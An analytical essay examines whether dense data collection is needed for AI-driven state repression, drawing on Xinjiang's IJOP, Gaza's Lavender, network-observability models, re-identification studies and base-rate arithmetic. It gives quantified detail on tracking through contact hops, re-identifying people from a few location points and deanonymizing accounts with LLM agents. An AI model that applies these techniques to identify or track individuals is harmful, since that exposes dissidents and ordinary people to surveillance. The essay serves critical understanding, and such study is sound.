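# How Much Data AI Repression Needs, and Whether Data Density Predicts Where It Spreads

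## The claim, and what counts as dense data

A government practises population targeting when it searches or scores everyone in a population to choose individuals for arrest, restriction or attack, instead of starting from a known suspect. Governments had this ambition before computers existed. *Data-Centric Authoritarianism* (Weber, 2025), a study of Chinese surveillance technology, reports that East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had one officer for every 166 citizens, or about one agent for every 6.5 counting regular informers and part-time spies. The Stasi could record conversations, but officers still had to listen to the tapes. Software now does part of that work. Police in Xinjiang, in north-west China, use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) to combine records on residents and flag people for investigation, and the Israeli military has reportedly used a system called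 Lavender to rate residents of Gaza as possible militants.

In both places the authorities record nearly everyone. This has led many people to believe that AI repression of this kind works only where the state already holds data on almost the whole population, and that an observer can therefore predict where it will appear next by counting cameras, phone records and registers.

Collection density is how much of a population's identity, movement, contacts and speech someone records, and how often, by any means. Sensor density is the part that comes from devices in public places, usually expressed as cameras per 1,000 residents. Figures for sensor density are much easier to find, so it is tempting to use them as a stand-in for collection density.

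### Three claims in one

In its strongest form the view runs like this. AI can pick opponents out of a crowd, but only if it has the crowd's data. Once a state has that data, somebody in power will use it. So to know where targeting will spread, follow the data. That is three claims, and they can fail separately:

- **Dense collection is necessary.** Forever Wars' *Kill Lists In The Age of Artificial Intelligence* makes this argument about Lavender: only the mass collection and retention of pattern-of-life data (records of people's daily routines) made its ratings possible.
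- **Dense collection is sufficient.** The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How AI and surveillance capitalism are undermining democracy* (2025) comes close to this, with the argument that data never stays confined to its innocent first purpose and "almost immediately becomes a tempting weapon" for people who want power over a society.
- **Dense collection forecasts where targeting appears.** Weber supplies the main premise, which is that China's surveillance equipment and the practices around it have already spread widely, even to poor autocracies such as Zimbabwe and Uganda. If data is the scarce ingredient and the machinery for gathering it is on sale, a map of installations ought to double as a map of future repression.

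One solid case of population targeting on thin records would refute the first claim. The second would fail if the government of a heavily recorded city left its opponents alone, or its defenders would at least have to say how long they would wait for targeting to begin. The third claim, about forecasting, is a matter of degree. Suppose that 60 countries out of 100 collect densely, that ten of those 60 practise targeting, and that none of the other 40 does. Dense collection is then necessary for targeting, yet anyone who predicts targeting in every dense country is wrong 50 times out of 60. Knowing that a country collects densely raises the estimated chance of targeting from one in ten to one in six, but recent unrest, regime type or weak legal limits might identify the ten far better. A fair test of the forecasting claim has to compare density with those predictors.

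Weber's exchange with sceptics already weakens the claim that dense data alone is enough for AI repression. Some observers hold that China's surveillance state rests mainly on police and informers, which foreign buyers of Chinese cameras cannot copy. Weber replies that other countries also have large security forces. Iran's Basij militia alone had roughly one million members in 2022, in a country of 89 million. Vendors also train their customers. In Zambia, Huawei engineers helped local officials get into opposition members' phones after the officials had tried and failed. This is a decent answer, but Weber accepts the sceptics' premise that data needs people to act on it, and argues only that such people are not rare. The answer therefore supports a weaker claim, that dense data is enough wherever a state already has the other things repression requires.

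Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, share the premise but make a different forecast. They argue that China spent decades adding digital tools to a network of neighbourhood committees, local cadres and community police stations, and that protest there has kept rising anyway. They expect ready-made surveillance packages to matter most in semi-democratic and hybrid regimes, which never had that human network and can now buy a partial substitute. Their forecast is based on regime type, and it points towards countries where data collection may still be fairly sparse.

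### What a working system requires

Any system that targets a population must collect data, use an identifier to join records about the same person, analyze them, apply a decision threshold, and then have officers able to act on the result.

The identifiers that link records get less attention than they deserve. *How China harnesses data fusion to make sense of surveillance data*, an analysis from CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, starts from the premise that the authorities learn little from video footage, hotel records or medical histories taken one at a time. These records become useful through data fusion, which joins them using an ID number, a phone or a face.

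Analysis, by contrast, can be crude. Human Rights Watch found in *China's Algorithms of Repression* that much of the IJOP appeared to run on simple conditional rules, such as one to investigate any driver who is not the car's registered owner.

The threshold is the point at which a score or a match becomes a reason to act. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that every predictive system needs one. If the police raise the threshold, they catch fewer innocent people but miss more real opponents. Extra data may make this tradeoff less severe, but someone still has to choose where to set the threshold.

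Then officers have to act. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, describes much the same sequence for air strikes, in which the military gathers, cleans and analyses intelligence, applies a certainty threshold, and seeks a commander's approval.

Identifying a person and deciding whether to detain them can take only a few seconds. Human Rights Watch (2021) described Blue Wolf, a phone app that Israeli soldiers reportedly use in the West Bank. A soldier scans a Palestinian's face, and the app finds the matching entry in a database of photos, family histories and security ratings. The screen then turns yellow, red or green to show whether the soldier should detain the person or let them pass.

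An invented example shows how one missing link can stop police from identifying people even when data collection is excellent. The police in a town of 50,000 want to know who attended an opposition meeting. The phone company can list the 400 handsets that connected to the nearest mast that evening, but shops in the town sell SIM cards without asking for a name. The police therefore cannot match the 400 numbers to people, and building more masts will not help.

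Suppose the shops do register buyers. The police have 400 names, many of them of people who merely live near the hall, and someone has to decide who counts. Six officers who can each visit three homes a day will need about three weeks to get through the list. If their chief adds anyone who phoned one of the 400, and the list grows to 6,000, the officers will need eleven months.

Real systems have gaps like this. CSET describes how Chinese officials have long struggled with "information islands", pools of data that one department holds and others cannot use. Human Rights Watch noticed that the IJOP app let officers record that a missing person "has left Xinjiang", which suggests that the system had no working link to its counterparts in the rest of China.

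The chain describes what a state can do but leaves out its aims. ChinaFile's *Key Takeaways*, a summary of findings from some 76,000 Chinese procurement notices, suggests that this omission is a problem for the sufficiency claim. ChinaFile found the same surveillance schemes inside and outside Xinjiang. It attributed the far more invasive monitoring in Xinjiang mainly to the authorities' choice to target every member of particular ethnic and religious groups.

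### Where the data comes from

The most visible sources of data are public sensors such as street cameras, number-plate readers and devices that log nearby phones. In East Jerusalem, cameras cover 95% of public areas, according to Tech Policy Press' *Artificial intelligence and the orchestration of Palestinian life and death*.

Telephone and internet networks are the second source, and they can provide data on people who never pass a camera. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* (Barez, Friend and colleagues) cites Russia's interception system, SORM, and India's Central Monitoring System, which lets the government tap communications without going through the service provider.

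The third kind of data is administrative and commercial records, usually created for another purpose. China's Police Cloud, a national programme of police data centres, draws on hotel stays, delivery records, supermarket memberships and petitions to the government, among other sources. Democracies have plenty of such data too. The AI company Anthropic pointed out in February 2026 that US agencies can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI can combine these scattered records into a picture of a person's life. Axios, in *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026), added that no federal privacy law limits what the government does with data it buys this way.

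The fourth source is officials who question people and search their phones. Xinjiang's authorities have sent out 200,000 cadres since 2014 to visit and watch residents, and the cadres type what they learn into apps. Soldiers who use Blue Wolf also collect data for it.

The number of cameras per 1,000 residents measures only the first of these sources, and not very well. In 2019 the Beijing authorities sought to build a platform that would pool footage from about 200,000 cameras, and eventually as many as a million, belonging to different departments. Connecting existing cameras to such a platform greatly increases the amount of footage an officer can search, but doesn't change the number of cameras per resident. The Stasi had an agent for every six or seven citizens, yet it would score very low on this measure.

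Counting street cameras would also misjudge Gaza, where they are a small part of the intelligence network. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that the Israeli military's tools there apparently rely on systematic surveillance of all residents, including data from before the war. RUSI calls the network one of the densest of any modern conflict zone, and describes it in terms of aircraft, satellites, intercepted communications and decades of archives.

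Repression sometimes hardly depends on cameras. Anastasopoulos and Lian recount how, during a 2022 run on rural banks in Henan province, local officials reportedly stopped depositors from travelling to protest by turning their pandemic health codes red. The officials needed to know who the depositors were and to have a phone app that already governed who could travel.

### Four tasks with different appetites

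Whether a given amount of data counts as dense also depends on what the police want to do with it.

Confirming identity is the task that needs the least data. An officer compares a face with the photo on a card or in a register, which takes one stored image and one new one. A state with a decent ID register can therefore check almost anyone with a few devices.

Locating a known person takes a stored record plus sensors in places where the person is likely to pass. Sensors at choke points, such as metro gates that much of a city passes through, matter more than uniform coverage. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) cites reports that by 2022 the authorities in Moscow had detained 141 residents over protests after identifying them through Sfera, the metro's face-recognition payment system. Police also reportedly arrested many past protesters ahead of big holidays,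 before anyone had planned a demonstration.

Mapping contacts requires records of who phones, meets or lives with whom. Cameras are poor at capturing this, but call logs are very good at it because each entry lists both people on the call. Police who hold one person's log therefore learn something about people whose data they never collected directly. This means that logs from part of the population can reveal information about a good deal more of it, and how much more depends on how people are connected.

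Predicting disposition means estimating from data whether a person whom nobody yet suspects is, or will become, an opponent. This task needs the most data, because the police must have records on everyone and some idea of what an opponent looks like in those records. Anastasopoulos and Lian call the gap between recognising someone already on file and judging millions of people without such prior information a difference "not of degree but of kind". Opponents are rare, so most of the people flagged will be innocent, and citizens change their habits once they learn what attracts attention. It is not clear that collecting more data solves either problem.

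But a state can still act on inaccurate predictions. Lavender reportedly treated frequent changes of phone and address as signs of militancy, although Sania and colleagues note that both are common in wartime. The IJOP flagged people for using a phone registered to someone else. So the dispute over whether dense data is "necessary" depends partly on whether people mean necessary for an accurate list of future opponents or for any list at all. An accurate list may require more data than any state has, but a government that accepts errors may need little more than a population register with a column for ethnicity.

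### The trouble with studying the worst cases

The evidence on these questions includes mathematical models of tracking, leaked files and police software, testimony, comparisons between cities, purchasing and trade records, and the results of earlier forecasts. The case studies are the richest of these, but their shared weakness is that researchers usually chose the place because repression had happened there.

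Sania and colleagues are unusually explicit about how they chose their cases. They compared six systems, from number-plate readers in the United States to the IJOP. They required credible evidence that each system used AI, served a surveillance, predictive-policing or information-control function, and had enough public documentation in English. They also sought a variety of political regimes, which is a strength of the study. They found that widespread data integration and police takeover of civil records recur in both democracies and autocracies, and they concluded that regime type does not fully explain where these features appear.

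But all six cases are places where somebody built a system. The study includes no country with equally well-joined records and no such system, so it cannot show whether joining records makes targeting more likely. The closest to a contrary case is SlimmeCheck, a welfare-fraud model that Amsterdam dismantled after bias audits. The study also looked for features that enable authoritarian practices and left those that restrain them for later work.

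This kind of selection weakens the evidence for the three claims unevenly. If every well-documented case of targeting involves dense data, that is some support for necessity, but less than it seems, because a researcher who requires evidence of AI has already excluded repression that relied on paper lists and informers. Such cases provide almost no evidence about sufficiency or forecasting. Testing those claims requires a sample chosen without looking at the outcome, such as every large city above a certain camera count, or every buyer of a particular system, including those where nothing much happened.

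## Models and measurements of how much coverage tracking requires

Mathematical models avoid the problem of studying only the worst cases, because a researcher can set coverage at any level, including levels at which no government has built a surveillance system, and calculate what an observer would see. They are useful for testing whether dense collection is necessary, but they can't show whether a government would act on what it saw.

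### Seeing many people through a few

*Quantifying Surveillance in the Networked Age* (Radaelli, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2018) models a population as a network in which people are points and any two who communicate share a link. An observer gains full access to a random fraction p of the people, perhaps through a malicious app, a hacked account or a court order. These people are "compromised" and everyone else is "clean". Observability is the share of people or communications that the observer can then see.

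Take one link. The observer misses it only if the people at both ends are clean, which happens with probability (1 − p)². So the observer sees a share

1 − (1 − p)²

of all direct links. With p = 1%, that is 1 − 0.99², or about 2%. The exact formula in the paper allows for the fact that nobody can be drawn twice, which makes no practical difference in a large population. The result holds whatever the shape of the network.

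People are much easier to see than links. Someone with k contacts escapes notice only if she and all k of her contacts are clean, so the observer sees her with probability

1 − (1 − p)^(k+1).

With p = 1% and 100 contacts, this comes to 1 − 0.99^101, or about 64%. The exponent is k + 1 because she may be compromised herself. For someone who is definitely not compromised, the exponent is k and the result is about 63%. Radaelli and colleagues define both versions, one for the whole population and one for its uncompromised members.

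A person counts toward the 64% if even one of her contacts is compromised, so the figure overstates how much the observer learns. The observer gets only what that contact has, which may be a phone number and a few messages. On average, the observer sees only 1% of a clean person's links, or one contact out of a hundred. That may be enough for police to check whether she has any tie to a suspect, but it is no use for identifying her whole circle.

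The returns to further access also differ a great deal between the two tasks:

| Share of people compromised | Direct links seen | Chance of seeing a person with 10 contacts | Chance of seeing a person with 100 contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.1% | 9.6% |
| 1% | 2.0% | 10.5% | 63.8% |
| 2% | 4.0% | 19.9% | 87.0% |
| 5% | 9.8% | 43.1% | 99.4% |
| 10% | 19.0% | 68.6% | over 99.9% |

An observer with access to 5% of the population will almost certainly see anyone who has 100 contacts, and more access adds almost nothing. This is data saturation, the point at which further collection adds little to a particular task. The same 5% reveals only one in ten links between people. To see 90% of links, the observer would need access to 68% of the population.

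### The phone network and the second hop

Radaelli and colleagues then used four weeks of call and text records from 1.4 million customers of one phone company. They linked any two customers who had been in touch, which gave about 6 million links.

If 1% of customers (some 14,000 phones) are compromised, the observer sees 2% of these links under the basic formula. But US rules have let intelligence agencies collect the records of a suspect's contacts too. Under this two-hop rule, the observer's share rises to 32% if the records cover a week and 46% if they cover a month, because people contact more people in a month. A third hop raises it to 98%. These figures count pairs of people who were in touch, however often, and call records don't show what anyone said.

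The shape of the network starts to affect coverage once there is a second hop. A hub, someone with a great many contacts, probably has at least one who is compromised, and the second hop then exposes all the others. Tight circles of friends limit coverage, because the second hop mostly leads back to people the observer has already seen. The real phone network had both hubs and tight circles.

*Detrimental network effects in privacy* (Houssiau, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2023), a later paper from the same group, reports that compromising 0.01% of phones, about 140 in this network, exposes 18.6% of communications under the two-hop rule. This looks far more dramatic than the 2018 figure, mostly because the later paper counts every call by a contact of a contact, which is one step further out. Even so, 140 phones is a small number for a police force. Houssiau and colleagues mention that a French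 agency has more than 10,000 phone numbers under surveillance at any one time.

A state can map nearly half of the links in a network without opening many people's records, provided that somebody has already collected everyone's. The observer can take the second hop only because the phone company keeps a log for every customer, so these findings don't prove that sparse data is enough for mapping contacts.

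### Half of London

The London result comes from a much rougher calculation. About 600 students at a European university carried phones that logged nearby phones over Bluetooth every five minutes for a month. For each hour and each square kilometre, Radaelli and colleagues worked out how likely a student was to come within range of at least one compromised phone. They fitted the curve 0.13 × ln(n) − 0.05 to the results, where n is the number of compromised phones per square kilometre, and applied it to London's census figures. By this estimate, an app on 1% of phones would pick up 56% of Londoners in a given hour, and an app on 10% would pick up 84%. On the fitted curve, each doubling of n adds about nine percentage points.

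Extrapolating from students to Londoners is the weak step. Students at one university share lecture halls, while two strangers in the same square kilometre of London may never come within Bluetooth range of each other. However, an app that used Wi-Fi would detect more people, because Wi-Fi has a longer range than Bluetooth. A single sighting in an hour gives only a rough position, not a route.

The method depends heavily on population density. Houssiau and colleagues estimate that in Utah, which has 15 people per square kilometre compared with London's 4,500, an app on 1% of phones would detect 9% of residents, and one on 10% would detect 38%.

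The general model has passed one test against real events. About 270,000 people installed a Facebook app that passed their friends' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Houssiau and colleagues combined that number with data on how many friends US users had, and calculated that the app should have reached 68.0 million US profiles. Facebook later counted 70.6 million. Roughly one account in 800 was therefore enough to expose about a third of accounts, because each account gave apps access to its friends' details. The result did not depend on a few people with enormous friend lists, since a cap of 500 friends would have cut the share only from 32.9% to 30.5%. The researchers note that this is a single data point, and their friend counts dated from 2011.

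### Sensors that move

Street coverage follows similar arithmetic. In *Quantifying the sensing power of crowd-sourced vehicle fleets*, O'Keeffe, Anjomshoaa and colleagues (2018) asked how many taxis would need sensors to scan a city. The intended uses were measuring air pollution and finding potholes, but a camera would travel the same routes. If a street receives a share q of all taxi movements, taxis with sensors that make N movements in a day miss it with probability (1 − q)^N. Averaging over all streets gives the expected coverage, and the predictions agreed well with taxi records from nine cities.

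Sensors on a small share of a city's taxis can scan many of its streets. In Beijing, 211 of 4,000 taxis, about 5%, were enough to scan half the streets in a day, and ten taxis chosen at random scanned a third of Manhattan. After that, each additional taxi adds much less coverage, because taxis keep returning to the same popular streets. To scan 80% of streets, a city would need sensors on about 65% of its taxis.

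Even these percentages overstate the fleet's coverage, because O'Keeffe and colleagues counted only streets that some taxi had used. In the Beijing data that was 49% of street segments, so the 211 taxis scanned about a quarter of the whole network. Someone who wanted to avoid notice might choose the quiet back streets that the taxis missed.

"Scanned" means that one car went past once in the day. In *High Resolution On-Road Air Pollution Using a Large Taxi-Based Mobile Sensor Network*, a study of Shanghai, most road segments got only one or two readings. *A survey of urban drive-by sensing* (2023) also reports that 100 taxis in Porto covered the map remarkably well at certain times but did not return often enough for some tasks. If a man spends ten minutes on a street each day and a camera car drives down it once at a random time, the camera car has about a 0.7% chance of recording him. It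 is far more likely to record where he parks his car overnight.

*RoboSense* (2026) applies the same coverage formula to driverless taxis, which may make such fleets more common. Faster vehicles pass more streets in a day, so a fleet of any given size covers more, but each added vehicle still adds less coverage as the fleet grows.

### Four points in an archive

Phone location records raise the different question of how much an observer must know about someone to find them in records without names. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye et al., 2013), which gives the best-known answer, found that four points, each a place and a time, singled out 95% of the people in a phone dataset of 1.5 million.

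Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021) ran a similar test in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, using three months of records from a million people. The records gave each person's position to the nearest phone mast and hour. Two of these points were enough to single out 69% of the people, three points 93%, and four points 98%.

Uniqueness very probably persists at national scale, though the evidence comes from a model rather than a national dataset. The model, by Farzanehfar and colleagues, estimates that four points would make 93% of people unique in a population of 60 million. The lower bound they derive is much weaker, at 22%, but a fifth point raises it to 87%. Critics had objected that someone who stands out among a million people may not stand out in a whole country. One of them, El Emam, estimated that only about 1% of people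 would be unique in a dataset of some 20 million. Farzanehfar and colleagues replied that his method assumes everyone who isn't unique matches exactly one other person. When they used it to extrapolate from 200,000 people to a million, it gave 30%, while the true figure was about 70%.

Hiding parts of the data gives uneven protection. *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?* (2025) reports recovering the real places and dates that the publisher had disguised in 100,000 Japanese users' records. Removing the link between one person's trips can help more. *Investigating Vulnerabilities of GPS Trip Data to Trajectory-User Linking Attacks* (2025) used datasets without user IDs and tried to find all of a person's trips from four known points. It measured success with an F-score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the person's trips that were found with the share of found trips that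 were actually theirs. The median score was 0.72 in one dataset and 0.28 in another.

The four points in the four-point result are what the observer must already know about the target. The observer then searches an archive that holds months of records on everyone in it, so the result doesn't show that surveillance needs little data, though people often cite it that way. The second hop likewise combines sparse knowledge with dense collection.

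### Putting names to traces and text

A unique trace doesn't include a name, and finding the name used to take an analyst hours. In a 2007 study, Krumm took GPS traces from 172 drivers, looked up their apparent home addresses in a directory, and named about 5% of the drivers.

Thees, Müller and Templ (2026), in *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, used AI agents that could search the web to identify people from location traces. They simulated traces around the real home and work addresses of 43 Swiss volunteers. The agents named 19 people and got 18 right, or 42% of the 43. Each trace cost an average of $2.24 and took 17 minutes, so a million traces would cost about $2.2 million and need no analysts. But the researchers' own manual searches suggested that only 25 of the 43 could be fully identified from public sources. Success depended partly on the type of building, since a trace can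 lead to a block of flats without showing which resident it belongs to, and partly on whether the person appeared in public directories or on an employer's website. A state with a compulsory address register would not have to rely on these public listings.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tried the same thing with text in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. They took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had publicly linked their accounts to LinkedIn, and removed the links and other direct identifiers. An AI agent correctly named 226 of them. Its recall, the share of findable people it correctly identified, was 67%, and its precision, the share of its answers that were right, was 90%. In a larger test, the researchers tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts among about 89,000. Their best method reached 45.1% recall at 99% precision, while an older method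 that compared lists of attributes reached 0.1% recall.

Those users had once publicly linked their accounts, so they were not trying very hard to hide. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made their recall figures too high.

Lermen and colleagues also estimate that their system would keep at least 9% recall at 90% precision even if only one account in 10,000 had a match. This would matter a lot to a police force looking for a few people in a large crowd, but the evidence for the estimate is thin. To reach that precision, the system could wrongly match only about one in a million of the people who have no counterpart. The researchers tested it on 5,000 such people, too few to establish such a low error rate. They themselves offer the wider conclusion as a conjecture.

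### Does cheap analysis lower the density needed?

Better analysis can make up for sparse data to some extent. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) reused a well-known set of anonymous Netflix film ratings. In the sparsest version of the test, AI agents recovered 79.2% of identities, against 56.0% for a classical matching method. Both had equally sparse data, so the gain came from better analysis.

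Analysis still depends on how much data people leave behind. Lermen and colleagues split each film fan's Reddit posts into two halves and tried to match them up again. At 90% precision, the same models matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned just one film in both halves and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, found a similar limit. They generated 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had public web pages, and gave them to 15 set-ups of AI models. The five best set-ups named the right person about 48% of the time. Six set-ups were right in 89% to 97% of the cases where they reported high confidence, so a user could discard their less confident answers. When the right person's name appeared in the search results, the models identified that person in 91% of cases, but even the best set-up's searches returned the name for only 53% of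 the interviews. Some models could name 15% to 28% of the people from training alone, so cutting off web access would not remove the risk.

All 822 of those people had identified themselves on Reddit and linked to pages about themselves. Wen and Li also tried 1,250 real interviews with working people, who were not chosen for their web presence, and could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4%. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the real interviews had no answer key and the direct attempts on them used a single, smaller model. Still, the choice of model alone can't easily explain the fall from 48% to 3.4%, and a likely reason is that many of the interviewees had little information about themselves online.

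Cheap analysis therefore lowers the amount of structured data an observer needs and removes most of the labour. It also makes old collections more useful, since forum posts from years ago can now serve as evidence of identity. It helps much less in tracking someone who appears in hardly any records.

### Which thresholds are low, and what they assume

Whether dense collection is necessary depends on whose collection is meant. Checking whether someone has any tie to a suspect, finding a known person's trace, and mapping much of a contact network all require access to very little data. But the last two depend on a nearly complete archive, which a phone company may hold even where the police hold almost nothing. Following someone through the day takes dense coverage of both places and hours, and none of these results lowers that requirement. None of this work tests whether data can predict a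 person's disposition, because every experiment had a correct identity or record to find.

The low thresholds also depend on assumptions that often fail in practice. The network formulas assume that people are compromised at random, but police can choose whom to compromise, and they will see more than the formulas suggest if they choose people with many contacts. Targets can also choose whom they talk to and which apps they use. If six organisers discuss their plans only with one another, an observer with random access to 1% of the population has about a 6% chance (1 − 0.99⁶) of having compromised at least one of them, and less if they avoid the app that the observer relies on. The 64% figure for a person with 100 contacts does not apply to such a group, and one informer in it would be more useful to the police than access to thousands of strangers' phones.

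The other assumption is that an identifier always leads to the right person. Newer phones change the addresses they broadcast over Wi-Fi and Bluetooth, which especially undermines the London calculation. People also share phones, or own several. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research*, a study of phone records from Shenzhen, reports that four points singled out about 75% of frequent callers, and that the share levelled off near 80% however many points the researchers added. Only 37% of mobile users there were frequent callers, compared with 80% in the United States, possibly because many people used more than one number.

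Errors of this kind compound in a map of contacts, because each link has two ends. If a register ties 70% of phones to the right person, only 49% of links will have the right names at both ends. If the state improves the register to 95%, that share rises to 90%, even with no new cameras or intercepted calls.

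## Why more data may not find dissidents

Hardly any of a million residents will turn against the government, which makes it hard for police to predict who will, even with excellent data.

### The arithmetic of rare opponents

Suppose one resident in 10,000 is a real threat, so that a population of one million contains 100 of them. The police run software that scores everyone. Its sensitivity (the share of real threats it flags) is 99%, and so is its specificity (the share of everyone else it correctly leaves alone). It flags 99 of the 100 threats. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900 people, which is 9,999. The probability that a flagged person is a real threat is therefore

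99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 0.98%.

More than 99% of the people the software flags are false positives, even though it is right about 99% of the population. Anastasopoulos and Lian use these odds and a case with rarer threats, ten in a million, where only about one flag in a thousand would be correct.

For half the flags to be correct, the software could wrongly flag only 99 of the 999,900 ordinary residents, or about one in 10,000. That would require cutting the false-positive rate a hundredfold. Raising sensitivity from 99% to 100% would hardly help, since it would add only one real threat to a list of 10,098 names.

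The police can also change the base rate, which is how common threats are among the people they search. If they scan only 5,000 people who have been in touch with a banned organisation, and 50 of those are active members, the same software flags about 50 members and 50 others. A larger share of the flags are correct because members are more common on this list. Contact mapping can produce such lists cheaply, but scanning them is closer to following up known suspects than to searching a whole population.

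A second test can help too, if it makes different mistakes. Suppose the police run the 10,098 names through another test that is also 99% sensitive and 99% specific, but whose errors are unrelated to those of the first. About 98 threats and 100 innocent people would remain. But if both tests react to a new phone and a change of address, the second will mostly flag the same people who have just moved house. Extra records are most useful when they are of a different kind, and more of the same may add very little.

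### The calibration dilemma

Anastasopoulos and Lian call the choice between false positives and missed opponents "the autocrat's calibration dilemma". They argue that better AI can shift this dilemma but not resolve it, because opponents will still be rare and citizens will still adapt, for example by leaving their phones at home. Officials will also distort the data they give the system, hiding incidents when their superiors want stability and exaggerating threats when their superiors want vigilance.

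There is some disagreement on that last point. In *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, an interview with the political scientist Rory Truex, Molly Roberts suggests that automated surveillance might reduce a government's dependence on officials whose incentives differ from its own. Both views could be true, since a machine can replace the officer who reads the reports while another officer still writes them.

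Anastasopoulos and Lian predict "threshold whiplash", in which a government tightens control at sensitive moments and then abruptly loosens it. Their main example is China's retreat from its zero-covid policy in December 2022, after nationwide protests against lockdowns and the health codes that enforced them. The example is imperfect because economic strain, as they note, also pushed Beijing to retreat, and because the authorities kept detaining protesters while relaxing the covid rules. The episode is decent evidence that a government may give up a control that burdens almost everyone, but the police did not loosen their search for dissidents.

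Better data can improve the whole range of error rates the police choose from, letting them catch the same number of threats with fewer false alarms. The arithmetic is fixed only for given error rates, so the claim that no amount of processing power can change it is too strong. The table compares two invented systems that search for 100 threats among a million people. In both, the scores of threats and of ordinary people follow bell curves of equal width, but the curves are farther apart in the better system.

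| Share of ordinary people flagged | Innocent people flagged | Threats caught, weaker system | Threats caught, better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99,990 | 80 | 100 |
| 1% | 9,999 | 42 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 17 | 94 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 6 | 82 |

If police will accept only 100 false positives, they catch six threats with the weaker system and 82 with the better one, where 45% of their flags are correct. The dilemma remains, because they still miss 18 people, but many police chiefs would welcome that result. However, the bottom row depends heavily on the bell curves, because it concerns the most unusual one in 10,000 ordinary people, and a real population probably contains more extreme cases than a bell curve allows.

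False positives also don't stop a government that is willing to tolerate them. At the Stasi's ratio of officers to citizens, a population of one million would have about 6,000 officers, so a list of 10,098 names would give each officer fewer than two people to investigate. Governments do spend on this scale. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) cites a Taiwanese estimate that China spent 1,332 billion yuan on internal security in 2019, compared with an official military budget of 1,190 billion. Law, a Hong Kong activist and former legislator, expects the expense to become a strain as China's economy slows. That may be right, but China has been able to bear the expense for a long time.

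Anastasopoulos and Lian would reply that false positives cause backlash. How much backlash seems to depend on who is wrongly flagged. Health codes could keep almost anyone in China out of a train station, whereas the broad flagging criteria in Xinjiang mainly affected minorities whose anger was less dangerous to Beijing. A government may also want people to know that innocence won't protect them. The dilemma therefore gives us good reason to expect mass prediction to be inaccurate, but much less reason to think governments won't use it.

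### How well rich records predict ordinary lives

The best-known test of how far more data can improve predictions about individuals is the Fragile Families Challenge, described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020). The organisers gave 160 teams of researchers data on 4,242 American families, with 12,942 variables covering the years from a child's birth to age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, the family's material hardship and whether the family had been evicted. The organisers withheld some of the true outcomes and scored the predictions against them.

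The score was a version of R², where 0 means no better than guessing the average for everyone and 1 means perfect prediction. The best entries reached only about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables did almost as well as the best machine learning models, so the thousands of extra variables about each family added very little.

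This should lower anyone's confidence that a detailed file makes a person predictable, but it doesn't settle what a police force could do. Researchers interviewed the families every few years, so they had no daily records of calls or movements, and 4,242 families is a small sample for machine learning. A model with a low R² can also still rank households usefully. Police who only want to visit the riskiest 1% of households may pick them better than chance, even if they can predict almost nothing about everyone else.

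National registers avoid the problem of small samples. *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* (Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues, 2024) draws on Danish records of health, work and income covering about six million people. Its model, life2vec, treats each life as a sequence of events, much as a language model treats text as a sequence of words. It was trained to predict, among other things, which people aged 35 to 65 would die within four years. The model did better than the other methods tested, with a reported accuracy of about 78% in a test group where deaths were far more common than in the general population.

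That is a real improvement in prediction, but the error rate is still far too high for finding rare people. At the same error rate, a search for 100 opponents among a million residents would correctly flag 78 of them and wrongly flag nearly 220,000 other people.

Political behaviour is probably harder to predict than death. Many fatal illnesses leave diagnoses in the same registers, deaths are easy to record correctly, and few Danes see a doctor less often to make themselves harder to predict. But some political signals are very informative. Someone who has organised two protests is much more likely than a neighbour to organise the next one. The Danish and American results apply most directly to people without such a history, who are the people that predicting disposition is supposed to identify.

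### When repression spoils the training data

Dissidents, unlike Danish patients, have good reason to hide. Yang argues in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* that this creates an "authoritarian data problem". An AI system learns to recognise dissent from examples of it, but repression makes people keep their views to themselves or profess views they don't hold. The examples become scarce and misleading, so the AI performs worse, and even collecting every post in the country may not fix this.

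Yang, a political scientist at Purdue University, tested the idea on censorship. Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, describes an early draft in which Yang used a Chinese social media company's model to score the political sensitivity of 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter. According to Pluralistic's *The surprising truth about data-driven dictatorships*, the posts dated from the start of the pandemic, before platforms had to censor certain posts about it, so Yang could treat them as fairly candid. He then varied how much people hid their views and measured how well AI trained on the resulting posts could censor.

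The AI's accuracy fell as repression increased. It fell most in a simulated crisis, when people stopped hiding their views and wrote things the AI had rarely seen. Adding more training posts from the same censored environment brought only "negligible improvements", in Farrell's words. Adding posts by Chinese-language users of Twitter, who could write more freely, improved accuracy significantly, but Pluralistic reports that the AI remained far less accurate than one trained on uncensored posts.

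Collecting more data can make up for fear that makes criticism rare, but not for fear that eliminates it. Suppose that one post in 1,000 would normally criticize the government, and that fear removes 95% of those. A million posts then contain 50 critical ones instead of 1,000, and collecting 20 million posts would bring the number back to 1,000. But if nobody dares to call for the leader's resignation, 20 million posts will contain no examples of such a call, just like the first million.

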